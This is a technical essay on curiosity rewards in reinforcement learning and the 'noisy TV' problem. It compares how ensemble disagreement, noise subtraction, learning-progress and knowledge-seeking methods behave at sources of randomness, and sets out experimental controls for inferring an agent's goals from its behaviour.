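Pathak and colleagues tested this on pairs of handwritten MNIST digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The disagreement reward fell to almost zero for both, while a reward for prediction error stayed higher for the random pairs. In the Unity maze with the television and remote control, the ensemble agent collected more task reward than an agent rewarded for prediction error, and without the television the two did about equally well. *InDRiVE* (2025) applies the disagreement method to train a world model for driving.

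A designer has to base the reward on the disagreement between the models and leave out any uncertainty that each model predicts on its own. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates why with a model that has plenty of data from a very noisy region. Its total predictive uncertainty peaks there, while the expected information gain about the fixed rules stays low.

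### When the models disagree for the wrong reasons

The reward at the screen takes time to fade. The average of n random frames typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so the disagreement falls roughly as 1/n. Models of the wall have no sampling error. After 100 frames in the example, the agent still gets a reward of 14 at the screen and none at a wall that the models have learned, so for a while it would prefer the noise. If the screen has 200 independent pixels, the disagreement is 200 times as large, and the agent would need 200 times as many frames to reduce it to the same level.

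With some noisy TVs, the disagreement may hardly fade. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tested ensembles in three settings, with five seeds (training runs with different random numbers) in each. In MiniGrid, a simple world of rooms and doors, one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values, and ensemble agents explored about as well with this noise as without it. In the games Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs, and the ensemble agents did badly. In Mario, they did even worse when the action showed random pixels instead of photographs.

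Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that ensembles fail when the trap contains many new images. One likely reason is that the models take the current frame as an input. While the television is on, that frame is a random image that none of the models has trained on, so training hasn't made their predictions agree. This can't be the whole explanation, because the noise in MiniGrid was random too. MiniGrid's observations are small grids with few possible values, which may be easier to generalise across than photographs.

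The models in an ensemble may also settle on different answers and continue to disagree. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, argue that disagreement is a sensible reward only if there is a single best model for every member to reach. They report that with complicated targets, the members do not converge on one model and the agent is still attracted to noise.

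*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that ensemble disagreement can depend on how the designer trained the models rather than on what they have left to learn. If the networks fit a fixed set of data exactly, the remaining variance comes from their random starting weights and is proportional to the square of a training setting. Doubling that setting would quadruple the agent's reward without changing what the agent knows.

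Ensemble disagreement can also fail in the opposite way, by giving no reward for something the agent could learn. In Young's central example, a hidden coin determines what an agent would see in a place it has never visited, and the agent's data carry no information about the coin. Models trained well enough across many such worlds all give the correct probability, 50%. Because they agree perfectly, the reward for going to look is zero, although one look would settle the question. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of the uncertainty fell about a thousandfold while the true uncertainty did not change. An agent that ignores a closed box may therefore have the goal of reducing its uncertainty but measure that uncertainty poorly.

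### Subtracting the predicted noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues use one network with two outputs, in a method they call aleatoric mapping agents. One output predicts the next observation, and the other predicts how far off that prediction will be because of noise. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted noise:

r = ‖x′ − μ‖² − η Σ vᵢ

Here x′ is the next observation, μ is the predicted observation, vᵢ is the predicted variance of pixel i, and η sets how much of the variance to deduct. For the screen that flips between 0 and 100, a trained network predicts a brightness of 50 and a variance of 2,500. Every frame has a squared error of 2,500, so with η = 1 the reward is zero.

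No one tells the network how noisy a pixel is. It learns this because training minimises, for each pixel,

(x′ − μ)² / v + λ log v

A large v shrinks the first term but increases the second. With λ = 1, the best v is the average squared error, which includes both noise and whatever the network has not yet learned. If the network learns something slowly, v can rise to match the error and cancel the reward, and the agent will give up on something it could have learned. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the deduction removes only noise, and that the predicted variance can be unreliable in unfamiliar places.

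In their own tests, the method was almost unaffected by the noise in MiniGrid, and it did better than ensembles, random network distillation and two forms of prediction error in the noisy versions of Mario and Space Invaders. But its resistance to noise depended on the settings. In one set of MiniGrid runs with λ = 0.1, the agent visited 100 new states without the television and 92 with it. With λ = 1, it visited 85 without the television and 5 with it.

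Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute this to MiniGrid's sparse observations, which tend to keep the network's noise predictions low. The correction is strong. In the formula, the best v is the average squared error divided by λ, so λ = 0.1 pushes the network towards a variance ten times too large. The deduction then exceeds the error on nearly every noisy frame, which makes the reward negative, and in MiniGrid the researchers set negative rewards to zero. That agent ignores the television partly because its designers made it discount errors heavily wherever it expects noise.

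Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found a noisy TV in an unmodified Atari game. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car around mazes, and the banks move to random positions whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent rewarded for prediction error in inverse dynamics features kept driving in and out of the maze and dropping dynamite. Neither the researchers nor the agent's model could predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. Adding the noise deduction to the same agent ended this behavior.

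A version that predicted pixels learned that the police chase only cars that rob banks, so it robbed none and explored without being chased. An observer could easily mistake this for a goal of obeying the law. In one of five runs, the agent stopped exploring altogether.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own remedy in 1991 was to reward learning progress, the fall in an agent's prediction error as its model is trained. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes the reward as

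r = log p(x′ | x, a, new model) − log p(x′ | x, a, old model)

Pure noise should give no reward, because a model doesn't get better at predicting it. In practice, this depends on which observation the designer uses to compare the model before and after training. In the simplest version, the reward is the fall in error on an observation after one training step on that same observation. Suppose the model predicts 50 for the flipping screen, where black is 0 and white is 100, and a white frame appears. If the training step moves the prediction 1% of the way towards 100, to 50.5, the squared error on this frame falls from 2,500 to about 2,450, for a reward of about 50. A black frame then moves the prediction back and gives a reward of about 50 again. The rewards continue indefinitely even though the model learns nothing overall. They would fade if each new frame moved the prediction less than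 the one before, as happens in a model that bases its predictions on counts of past frames.

This fits the results from the half-noisy grid world in *Curiosity-Critic*, where every agent starts on the noisy side. Over five seeds, an agent with the one-step reward spent 14.6% of its early steps in the learnable half and 32.2% of its last 5,000. It did far better than the agent rewarded for raw error, but worse than an agent that moved at random.

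The other choice is how far apart the two models should be. Kim and colleagues point out that if the old model is too recent, slow learning looks like no learning and the agent gives up on hard material. If it is too old, the agent is still rewarded for improvements that are already over. Comparing with a much older model also means storing all the models in between, which they consider impractical for large networks when there are more than about three models. Their solution, γ-Progress, compares the current model with a running average of its earlier versions.

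"Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity" tested the γ-Progress reward on an agent that stood in the middle of a room and could only turn its head. Spheres surrounded it, some moving at random and others chasing, imitating or playing peekaboo. The γ-Progress agent built better models of its world than agents using random network distillation or ensemble disagreement.

Both choices assume that a model's errors show what it is learning. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that training often passes through plateaus, where the error stays level while the network is still changing in useful ways. A reward for falling error is zero on a plateau and negative if the error briefly rises, so the agent may leave just before its predictions improve. In-context learners, which adapt by reading their past observations instead of changing their weights, face a further limit. Measuring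 learning progress requires testing a model on something it has already seen, and *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* shows that an in-context learner's prediction errors do not, in general, provide such a test.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues propose a version called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which avoids both the one-step trap and the stored models. The agent trains a model of its world and, alongside it, a small error model. The error model learns what error the previous version of the world model would be expected to make for a given observation and action. The reward is

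r = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

The current model predicts each new observation before training on it, so memorising a random frame earns no reward. Because of the logarithm, the reward depends on the proportion by which the error falls. If the screen's squared error goes from 2,515 to 2,500, as in the table of three models, the total reward is 0.006. Halving the error at the wall gives 0.69, whether the error falls from 900 to 450 or from 2 to 1. An LPM agent might therefore linger at a perfectly predictable wall because its error there, though already tiny, is still shrinking.

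Hou and colleagues use an expected error for the previous model because a single error can be low by luck, which would make the reward negative even when the model has learned something. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain about the fixed rules, meaning that one increases with the other. Their theorem shows only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that under certain conditions the two reach zero together. The proof also assumes that noise has the same bell-curve distribution everywhere, which isn't true of a room with a noisy television in one corner.

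### Counting improvement everywhere

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from a different problem, which is that learning about one place can make a model worse or better at others. After every training step, the ideal reward would add up the change in the model's error over everything the agent has seen. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step.

Most of the sum cancels, however. Suppose the error on one view is 10 when the agent sees it, and later training lowers it to 6, then 3, then 1. The improvements are 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 10 − 1. Without discounting, the total credit for a visit is simply the error at the time minus the error at the end of training. For a model that trains long enough, the final error is the noise floor, so the reward becomes

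r = current error − estimated noise floor

This resembles aleatoric subtraction, but a separate network, the critic, estimates the floor by learning to predict the error that remains just after each training step. If its estimate for a noisy place is too low, the agent keeps going back, which gives the critic more data and raises the estimate until the reward is gone. The critic's average estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor by step 400 of 35,000, long before the world model had learned the other half. When learning plateaus, though, the error is about as high after a training step as before it, so the critic would presumably treat something hard to learn as noise.

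The agent spent 70.9% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, and its world model ended with an error of 1.86 there, the lowest of any agent without access to the true noise floor. An agent that had access to the noise floor spent 95.3% of its late steps in the learnable half and reached an error of 1.74. Time spent near noise is the most direct measure of fixation in any of these experiments, but the comparison did not include an ensemble.

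### The methods under noise

Hou and colleagues compared LPM with several rival methods in 2025. On noisy MNIST, over five runs, the LPM reward reached zero for both random and predictable pairs after about 150 training steps. Aleatoric subtraction took about 400 steps and gave the random pairs a higher reward in the meantime. The task has no actions, so it shows what reward the noise would offer but doesn't test whether an agent would have time to act on the difference.

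The next experiment measured how many of 2,176 states agents visited in MiniWorld, a three-dimensional maze with three rooms, using ten seeds per method. LPM visited the most states when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when doing nothing brought up a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states visited 1,276, and LPM came a close second with about 1,269, a figure inferred from the averages. LPM therefore visited fewer states without noise than with the noisy wall. Noise should not help an agent explore, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

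The Mountain Car test with the freezing noise action used five seeds. The table shows each agent's coverage in per cent, with the spread between runs.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with the noise action | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 | 33.1% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 | 38.5% |
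| Aleatoric subtraction | 33.0 ± 12.3 | 13.2 ± 4.6 | 60.0% |

LPM lost the least coverage, but its lead over the ensemble is less clear than the last column suggests. With noise, the two differ by 6 points, well within LPM's spread. The ensemble lost more mainly because it had covered more without noise.

Lost coverage also measures fixation only indirectly. The noise comes on whenever the agent sets an extra control above zero, so an agent that set it at random, evenly around zero, would spend half its steps frozen even if noise didn't attract it. The comparison includes no such agent, and nobody reports how often each method used the control.

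Aleatoric subtraction did worst of these four methods here but best in the tests by Mavor-Parker and colleagues. The tasks could explain the difference, but so could the tuning, which was done by different people. The MiniGrid results show how much a single setting can affect performance. Each group also found that its own method coped best with noise, which is another reason not to treat any of these rankings as fixed.

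### What an observer would see

The table gives the expected interest in a television that shows static, for an agent with other things to explore.

| Reward | Early on | After long watching | What could prolong the interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Strong | Lasting | Nothing further is needed |
| Ensemble disagreement | Strong | Fading | Many new images, or models that do not converge |
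| Aleatoric subtraction | Strong until the network learns the noise level | Fading | Too small a deduction |
| One-step learning progress | Moderate | Weaker, but possibly lasting | Training steps that never get smaller |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Slight | Negligible | An inaccurate error model |
| *Curiosity-Critic* | Brief | Negligible | A noise floor set too low |

At first, an ensemble agent would look the same as one rewarded for prediction error, because both would go to the television and stay there. Their behavior would differ only as the ensemble's models converge, which takes longer for noisier screens. Even then, several of these rewards could explain a loss of interest, and how quickly interest fades depends as much on the network and its settings as on the reward.

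Even late in training, the time an agent spends at the television can wrongly suggest that it is seeking noise. One version of *Curiosity-Critic* used a simple table of past errors in place of the critic network. It spent 68% of its last 5,000 steps in the noisy half, more than the agent that moved at random, yet its world model finished with an error of 1.91 in the learnable half, the second lowest of any agent without privileged information. By then the learnable half had little reward left, and the researchers had raised all negative rewards to zero, so chance errors in the table could still produce small positive rewards in noisy cells.

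## What each candidate goal predicts at a source of noise

Before using a noisy TV as a test, an observer should write down the candidate goals and work out what each would lead an agent to do there. Otherwise the observer can explain almost any behaviour afterwards. Goals about the world or observations are fairly easy to work through. Goals about beliefs take more care, because "the agent wants to reduce its uncertainty" describes several goals, some of which lead to opposite behaviour.

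### Rewards on beliefs

In an ordinary POMDP, the agent's reward r(s, a) depends on the hidden state s and the action a. Araya-López and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP in 2010. It keeps the states, actions and observations but replaces the reward with ρ(b, a), which depends on the belief b. Any ordinary reward can take this form, as an average over the belief:

ρ(b, a) = Σ b(s) r(s, a)

But ρ can also be a function that no such average could produce. The standard example is negative entropy, where N is the number of possible states:

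ρ(b) = log₂ N + Σ b(s) log₂ b(s)

This reward is zero when every state is equally likely and reaches its maximum, log₂ N, when the agent is certain.

When the householder with the alarm panel is 90% confident that the house is safe, the negative-entropy reward is 0.53. A green light raises it to 0.84 and a red light lowers it to 0.06. Green has a probability of 87.5%, so the average reward after looking is 0.74. Looking therefore raises the expected reward, even though a red light would leave the householder less certain. If the householder instead wants the house to be safe, the expected reward is 0.9 before looking and still averages exactly 0.9 afterwards, so looking helps only if the panel's colour could change what the householder does next.

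Looking increases the agent's reward on average because negative entropy is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards towards certainty. Araya-López and colleagues proved that a convex reward function ρ also makes the agent's long-run value convex in its belief, so existing planning algorithms for POMDPs need only limited changes. Molloy gives a simpler reward of this kind, the total distance between the agent's probabilities and equal probabilities. With a minus sign in front, the same formula rewards the agent for staying uncertain.

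In a ρ-POMDP, the agent normally knows the rules of its world and holds a belief about the current state. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* distinguishes uncertainty about the state from uncertainty about unknown rules, which other methods address. An unknown rule can be treated as a hidden quantity that never changes, so an agent watching a television can have one belief about which image is showing and another about how often each image appears.

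### Four frames and three actions

Suppose a television shows one of four frames at every step, chosen at random with probability 1/4 each, regardless of what it showed before. The agent can watch the screen, look at a blank wall, or switch the television off, which leaves the screen black until somebody switches it on again. The agent knows what the wall and the black screen look like, but at first it doesn't know how often each frame comes up. The frames carry no information about anything else. The figures below are calculations from these assumptions, not experimental results.

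An agent rewarded for surprise gets about 2 bits for every frame it watches and nothing from the wall or the black screen. It should therefore watch forever, and switch the television back on if somebody switches it off.

An agent rewarded for information gain about the fixed frame probabilities also starts by watching. Suppose it begins by treating every combination of the four probabilities as equally likely. Its expected gain from the next frame is the surprise it expects now minus the surprise it would expect, on average, if it knew the probabilities. Before the first frame, these are 2 bits and 1.56 bits, so the expected gain is 0.44 bits, or 0.30 nats. (A nat is the unit that comes from using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

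After t frames, the expected gain from one more is roughly

1.5/t nats

The 1.5 comes from the three probabilities the agent has to learn, each of which contributes about 1/(2t). The fourth probability follows from the other three. The gain is 0.014 nats after 100 frames and 0.0015 after 1,000. Over the first thousand frames, the expected gains add up to about 8 nats, or 12 bits, while a surprise-seeking agent collects about 2,000 bits.

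This agent should leave once it can gain more information elsewhere. In an empty room it might never leave, because 0.0015 nats is still more than it would gain from looking at a blank wall. To see the agent's interest fade, an observer therefore has to give it something else to learn.

The formula also assumes that the agent regards the probabilities as fixed. If it thinks they may drift, old frames become poor evidence, and it always has a little more to learn. Even without drift, some hypotheses are hard to rule out. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives the example of a hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. An agent that takes similar hypotheses about the television seriously has a reason to check it again after the date of the supposed change.

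### Information about the current frame

An agent may instead want to find out which frame is showing now. Before it looks, the four frames are equally likely, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. Looking reduces this to zero, a gain of 2 bits. Then the television picks a new frame at random, and the uncertainty returns to 2 bits. This agent should watch for ever too, even after it has learned everything about how the television works.

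If the frame never changed, the agent would gain 2 bits once and nothing afterwards. When the hidden state stays the same, the expected gains can't add up to more than the agent's initial uncertainty. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* uses this kind of reward for tasks in which the agent observes a fixed hidden state as often as it likes and then commits to a choice. The same reward could fail badly at a television that keeps drawing new frames, because the agent could put off its choice until the last possible step. It would do so if it valued a nat of information as much as a unit of reward, did not discount the future, and each look cost less than 1.39 units (2 bits in nats).

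The result also depends on when the designer measures the agent's uncertainty. The 2 bits are the difference between the agent's uncertainty just before a look and just after it. If the reward is instead the fall in uncertainty from the end of one step to the end of the next, the agent gets 2 bits for the first frame and nothing more, because each new draw adds 2 bits of uncertainty and the next look removes them.

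Surprise and information about the current frame give equal rewards here because the agent sees the screen perfectly. Suppose instead that its camera reports the correct frame 70% of the time and each of the other three frames 10% of the time. Every report still has a surprise of 2 bits, but it removes only 0.64 bits of uncertainty about the frame. If the camera produced reports at random, the surprise would still be 2 bits, but the information would be zero. With that much noise in its own sensor, rather than in the television, an agent that wants to know what is on the screen would have no reason to look, but a surprise-seeking agent would be as interested as before.

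### Certainty-seeking goals

A reward for being certain leads to different behaviour from a reward for becoming certain. Suppose the agent's reward at each step is minus its remaining uncertainty about the television, in bits. If it watches, it knows the frame and gets 0. If it ignores the television, it gets −2, because the frames keep changing while it looks away. If it switches the television off, it knows that the screen is black and also gets 0, so watching and switching off are equally good.

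The tie breaks once the agent has something else to keep track of. If there is a second television in another room, watching either one leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the other, while switching both off leaves none. An agent with this goal might switch things off around the house, and an observer could easily think it was trying to save electricity.

An agent with the opposite goal, a reward for uncertainty about the current state, does best by leaving the television on and looking away. This is the only goal considered here that makes looking away better than both watching the television and switching it off, even when all three actions carry the same penalty.

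An agent can also seek predictability by minimising surprise. Each frame it watches gives it 2 bits of surprise, while the wall and the black screen give it none, so it should look away or switch the television off. Watching can satisfy a certainty-seeking agent, which only needs to know what is on the screen once it has looked, but a surprise-minimising agent needs to predict each frame before looking, and it can't predict noise.

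*SMiRL* (2019) trained surprise-minimising agents by giving them larger rewards for states familiar from earlier in the same episode. It argues that in an unstable world, a novelty-seeking agent can just watch things change, while a surprise-minimising agent has to learn skills that keep its surroundings stable.

*Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* (2021) describes a setup much like the television with an off switch. Two policies take turns controlling the same agent, one seeking surprise and the other avoiding it. In one environment, the agent starts in a noisy room with an open door to a dark room. The surprise-avoiding policy first learned to walk into the dark room and later to shut the door behind it. Shutting the door made it harder for the other policy to get back to the noise on its next turn, so the agent might not have learned to do this without an opponent. A policy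 trained only to minimise surprise can also learn to walk into the dark room.

A reward for familiarity can delay the agent's looking away from the television. Suppose an agent judges an image's familiarity by counting how often it has seen it, starting with a count of one for each of the four frames and for the blank wall. If it has already watched 100 frames, about 25 of each, its first look at the wall has a surprise of log₂ 105, or 6.7 bits, compared with 2 bits for another frame. The wall becomes less surprising than a frame after about 25 looks, when its count catches up with each frame's, but the total surprise from looking away falls below the total from staying only after about 100 looks. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead would therefore keep watching a television that it would have avoided from the start, and it would appear to seek surprise even though its goal is to avoid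 it.

### Goals that the television does not affect

The four frames, like the noisy TV in the spare room, are useless both to a householder who wants the house to be safe and to one who wants to be sure whether it is. The first has a world-state goal and the second a belief-directed goal, but both should ignore the television. If they have something else to do, watching also delays it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a delay of 100 steps reduces the present value of a later reward by 63%.

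This prediction holds only if the goal has nothing to do with the television. Someone who wants to save electricity has a world-state goal and will switch the television off, as a certainty-seeking agent might. So the observer has to decide in advance which facts about the world the candidate goal covers.

Some observation goals favour watching the television for ever. An agent that gets a reward of 1 whenever the image changes would earn an average of 0.75 per step at the television and nothing at the wall. An agent that gets the same reward for seeing one particular frame would earn an average of 0.25 per step at the television. Neither goal depends on what the agent expects or believes. If the television showed the four frames in a fixed order, the reward for changing images would rise to 1 per step, while a surprise-seeking agent would lose its reward as it learned the order.

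### Why "wanting to reduce uncertainty" is too vague

Belief-directed goals therefore predict different behavior at the television, depending mainly on what the belief is about. An agent that wants to learn the frame probabilities watches for a while, then leaves if there is something better to learn. One that wants to discover each new frame never leaves, and one that wants to know about the locks never starts watching. An observer could reasonably describe all three as wanting to reduce their uncertainty.

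The prediction also depends on what the agent values about its belief. Two agents may both care about the current frame, but one rewarded for each discovery needs the television to stay on, while one rewarded for being certain would get just as much reward from a black screen.

A long stay at the television is evidence for some of these goals and against others. It is not evidence for belief-directed goals as a class, and a goal of observing changing images predicts it just as well.

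### Knowledge-seeking agents

Work on knowledge-seeking agents directly compares two of these goals. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent, and replaces its externally supplied rewards with the goal of exploring the world completely.

Such an agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how its world works. Each hypothesis ν has a weight w(ν), the probability that it is true, and gives a probability ν(e) to the next observation e. The agent's overall prediction is the weighted average:

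ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

The entropy-seeking agent gets a reward of −log ξ(e), which is the surprise of the observation. The information-seeking agent, which Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed for worlds with randomness, is rewarded for the fall in its uncertainty about the hypotheses:

reward = entropy of w before the observation − entropy of w after it

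*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes the same goal as information gain about the fixed parameters that define the environment.

In a world without randomness, every hypothesis gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1, so the agent can be uncertain about an observation only if it doubts which hypothesis is true. Seeking surprise therefore also leads to knowledge. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents both do as well as possible in the long run in such worlds, each by its own measure. In a random world, an observation can also be uncertain because the hypotheses predict noise, and the entropy-seeking agent gets the same reward whether its uncertainty comes from noise or from doubt about the hypotheses.

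Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about a television: it shows one of four frames at random, each with equal probability, or it always shows the first frame. Averaged over both hypotheses, the first frame has a probability of 0.625 and each of the others 0.125. An entropy-seeking agent therefore expects 1.55 bits from a look, the entropy of that prediction, while an information-seeking agent expects 0.55 bits, the information a look should provide about which hypothesis is true. If the second frame appears, both agents know that the television is random. Each further look is then worth 2 bits to the entropy-seeking agent, up from 1.55, and nothing to the information-seeking agent.

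### The noise tile

Aslanides tested these agents in AIXIjs, a program that runs simplified versions of them in a web browser. The maze was a 10-by-10 grid, and the agent could sense only whether each neighbouring tile was a wall. One tile next to the start produced random observations from a set so large that each was less likely than anything the agent expected to find by exploring.

Two entropy-seeking agents stayed to watch the noise and did not explore. One had the reward −log ξ(e), and the other had −ξ(e), which also favours unlikely observations but has an upper limit. The information-seeking agent ignored the noise and explored normally.

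This is unusually clean evidence that the agents' goals cause the difference in their behavior. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that these agents differ from one another only in their utility functions. The agents all learn from observations by the same rule and plan with the same algorithm, usually six steps ahead. In the deep-learning experiments, by contrast, each method had its own networks and settings.

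However, the experiment was a demonstration, and Aslanides designed the tile as a trap. As in the half-noisy grid world, the agents started beside the noise, so the result doesn't show that they would travel to find it. Watching the tile also could not change the information-seeking agent's beliefs. The result matches the prediction for an agent with nothing left to learn about a television, but it doesn't test the gradual loss of interest that 1.5/t describes.

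Aslanides also compared the agents in a maze with no noise tile but with a dispenser, a tile that gave 100 points with probability 0.75 at each step. In one version, the agents knew the layout and were uncertain only about the dispenser's location. In the other, they had to learn about each tile separately. The table shows the percentage of reachable tiles each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with the standard deviation.

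| Agent | Layout known | Layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | 77.2 ± 20.6 | 98.8 ± 0.9 |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −ξ(e) | 66.2 ± 27.4 | 86.9 ± 7.8 |
| Entropy-seeking, reward −log ξ(e) | 65.9 ± 29.6 | 72.7 ± 10.0 |

The information-seeking agent explored most in both versions, but when the layout was known, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Part of the gap between the two entropy-seeking agents may come from the planner, which requires an upper limit on the reward. Because −log ξ(e) has no upper limit, the researchers had to choose one arbitrarily.

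In the known layout, once an agent had found the dispenser, its only remaining uncertainty was whether the tile would give points at the next step. A 75% chance has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the entropy-seeking agents stayed there, as Aslanides and colleagues report. They stayed because they could not predict the points, which had no value to them, though an observer would naturally assume that they wanted the points.

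After finding the dispenser, the information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn, so every action was worth zero and it wandered at random. Such an agent could walk past a noisy television, or even stop there for a while, by chance. An observer therefore needs to know how often a randomly moving agent would be near the screen.

When the layout was unknown, the information-seeking agent walked past the dispenser and kept exploring. Aslanides and colleagues note that it still gained a little information from tiles it had already visited. This gain declines slowly, as it does at the four-frame television, where each new observation improves an estimate by less than the one before.

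An agent can also combine this goal with ordinary rewards. Aslanides describes BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore, which pursues rewards until the information it could gain within a certain number of steps exceeds a threshold, then seeks information for a while. At the four-frame television, the expected gain from another 100 frames is about 1.5 ln(1 + 100/t) nats. With a fixed threshold of 0.1 nats, the television alone would stop triggering exploration after about 1,450 frames. But the threshold in BayesExp falls towards zero over time, so the agent could keep returning at longer and longer intervals. These visits would not count as fixation, because their rate falls with experience, but an observer who saw only one visit couldn't distinguish it from fixation.

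### Goals and predicted behaviour

The table gives the long-run reward per step for each action at the four-frame television. The values are in bits, except in the last three rows, which are in units of reward. All the values exclude the penalty for moving or pressing the switch. The predictions assume that the agent plans well and has something else to do.

| Goal | Watch | Ignore | Switch off | Predicted behaviour |
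|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 2 | 0 | 0 | Watches for ever |
| Information gain about the fixed frame probabilities | Falls towards 0 | 0 | 0 | Watches, then leaves |
| Information gain about the current frame | 2 | 0 | 0 | Watches for ever |
| Low uncertainty about the current frame | 0 | −2 | 0 | Watches or switches off; switches off if it has other things to track |
| High uncertainty about the current frame | 0 | 2 | 0 | Leaves it on and looks away |
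| Low surprise | −2 | 0 | 0 | Looks away or switches off |
| A state of the world unrelated to the television | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores it |
| Certainty about something unrelated to the television | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores it |
| Seeing images change | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | Watches for ever |

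## Designing the test and weighing the result

Suppose an observer puts an agent in a room with a noisy television and the agent never leaves. A reward for surprise would explain this, but so would a reward of 1 for being next to the television and 0 for being anywhere else. The second reward is a world-state goal, which doesn't depend on what the agent can predict. Staying is the best policy for both goals, so watching the agent for longer wouldn't show which one it has.

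This ambiguity is a central difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an extreme case. One can define the reward for each action in each state as the logarithm of the probability that the agent chooses that action there. This made-up reward fits any behaviour perfectly, whatever the agent's actual goal was.

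Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the ambiguity into a harmless part and a part that an experimenter can remove. The first part is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount in every state, doesn't change how an agent behaves in any environment. The second arises because a single environment may never force the agent to choose between two things it might want. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths. Adding walls reveals the reward at y, because the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

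Amin and Singh also simulated this on grids of 100 squares, with one square worth 10 and five worth 1. With a single maze, even the best of the many set-ups they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 on its worst square. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments whose rules of movement differ enough can determine a reward on states, up to a constant.

### Varying only what the agent believes

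An observer can add walls to an environment to tell a reward at x from a reward at y. To tell a reward on states from a reward on beliefs, the observer has to vary what the agent believes, and should hold the state of the world and the observations fixed while doing so. If the agent's behaviour then changes, a goal about states or observations alone can't explain the change.

In the strictest version, the observer makes two copies of an agent and gives them different experience, so that only one can predict a particular sequence of frames. The observer then puts each copy in the same room and plays that sequence on the television. The copies should behave the same way if the agent wants to be next to the television, and differently if it seeks surprise.

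Agents with world-state goals also act on their beliefs, so the observer must manipulate a belief about something the agent has no other use for. Most experiments can only approximate these conditions, and each control below rules out a different rival explanation.

### The controls

The simplest control is a recorded loop, which replaces the random frames with the same images in a fixed, repeating order, such as 1, 3, 2, 4. Each frame has only one successor, so even a model that sees just the current frame can learn the loop. Once the agent has learned it, a reward for surprise gives the agent no reason to watch. An agent that likes the images, likes seeing them change, or wants to be near the screen should stay. Showing a still picture on the same screen can then distinguish an agent that likes change from one that wants to be near the screen. The observer should let the agent learn the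 loop before the test, because an agent rewarded for learning progress will find a new loop more interesting than noise.

**Advance notice of the next frame.** A loop changes the television as well as the agent's beliefs, so someone could still argue that the agent has a world-state goal of being near random devices. The observer can test this by leaving the television random and sounding one of four tones before each frame to announce which frame is coming. An agent that has learned what the tones mean can predict every frame, so the screen doesn't surprise it.

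The tones are themselves unpredictable, so the agent must hear them equally well in the corridor. Otherwise they would give it a reason to stay near the television. The tones might also be unpleasant, so a comparison group should hear the same four tones paired with the images at random. Both groups then receive the same tones and images in the same proportions, but only one can use the tones to predict the images. The agent's model must also take the tone as an input. Random network distillation doesn't forecast anything, so advance notice of the image should not change its reward.

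The test should include a noise source that looks nothing like a television, because an agent may have learned to like screens, for example if a screen was near the reward during training. An agent that seeks surprise should also go to a speaker playing random tones or a floor that shakes at random.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) includes something close to this control by accident. Its comparison agent was rewarded for prediction error in inverse dynamics features. In three-dimensional mazes where it could fire a weapon, the agent kept firing until it ran out of ammunition. The researchers then removed the firing action, and in the videos the agent tended to get stuck near walls with varied textures, where they think a small movement changes the view most. With no task reward, its score for area covered was 72 with the weapon and 87 without it, compared with 191 and 217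 for the same learning algorithm with no curiosity reward. A reward for prediction error could explain both the firing and the time spent near walls, whereas a liking for gunfire would explain only the firing. However, the explanation for the walls is a hypothesis from watching videos, and the walls were hard for that model to predict rather than random.

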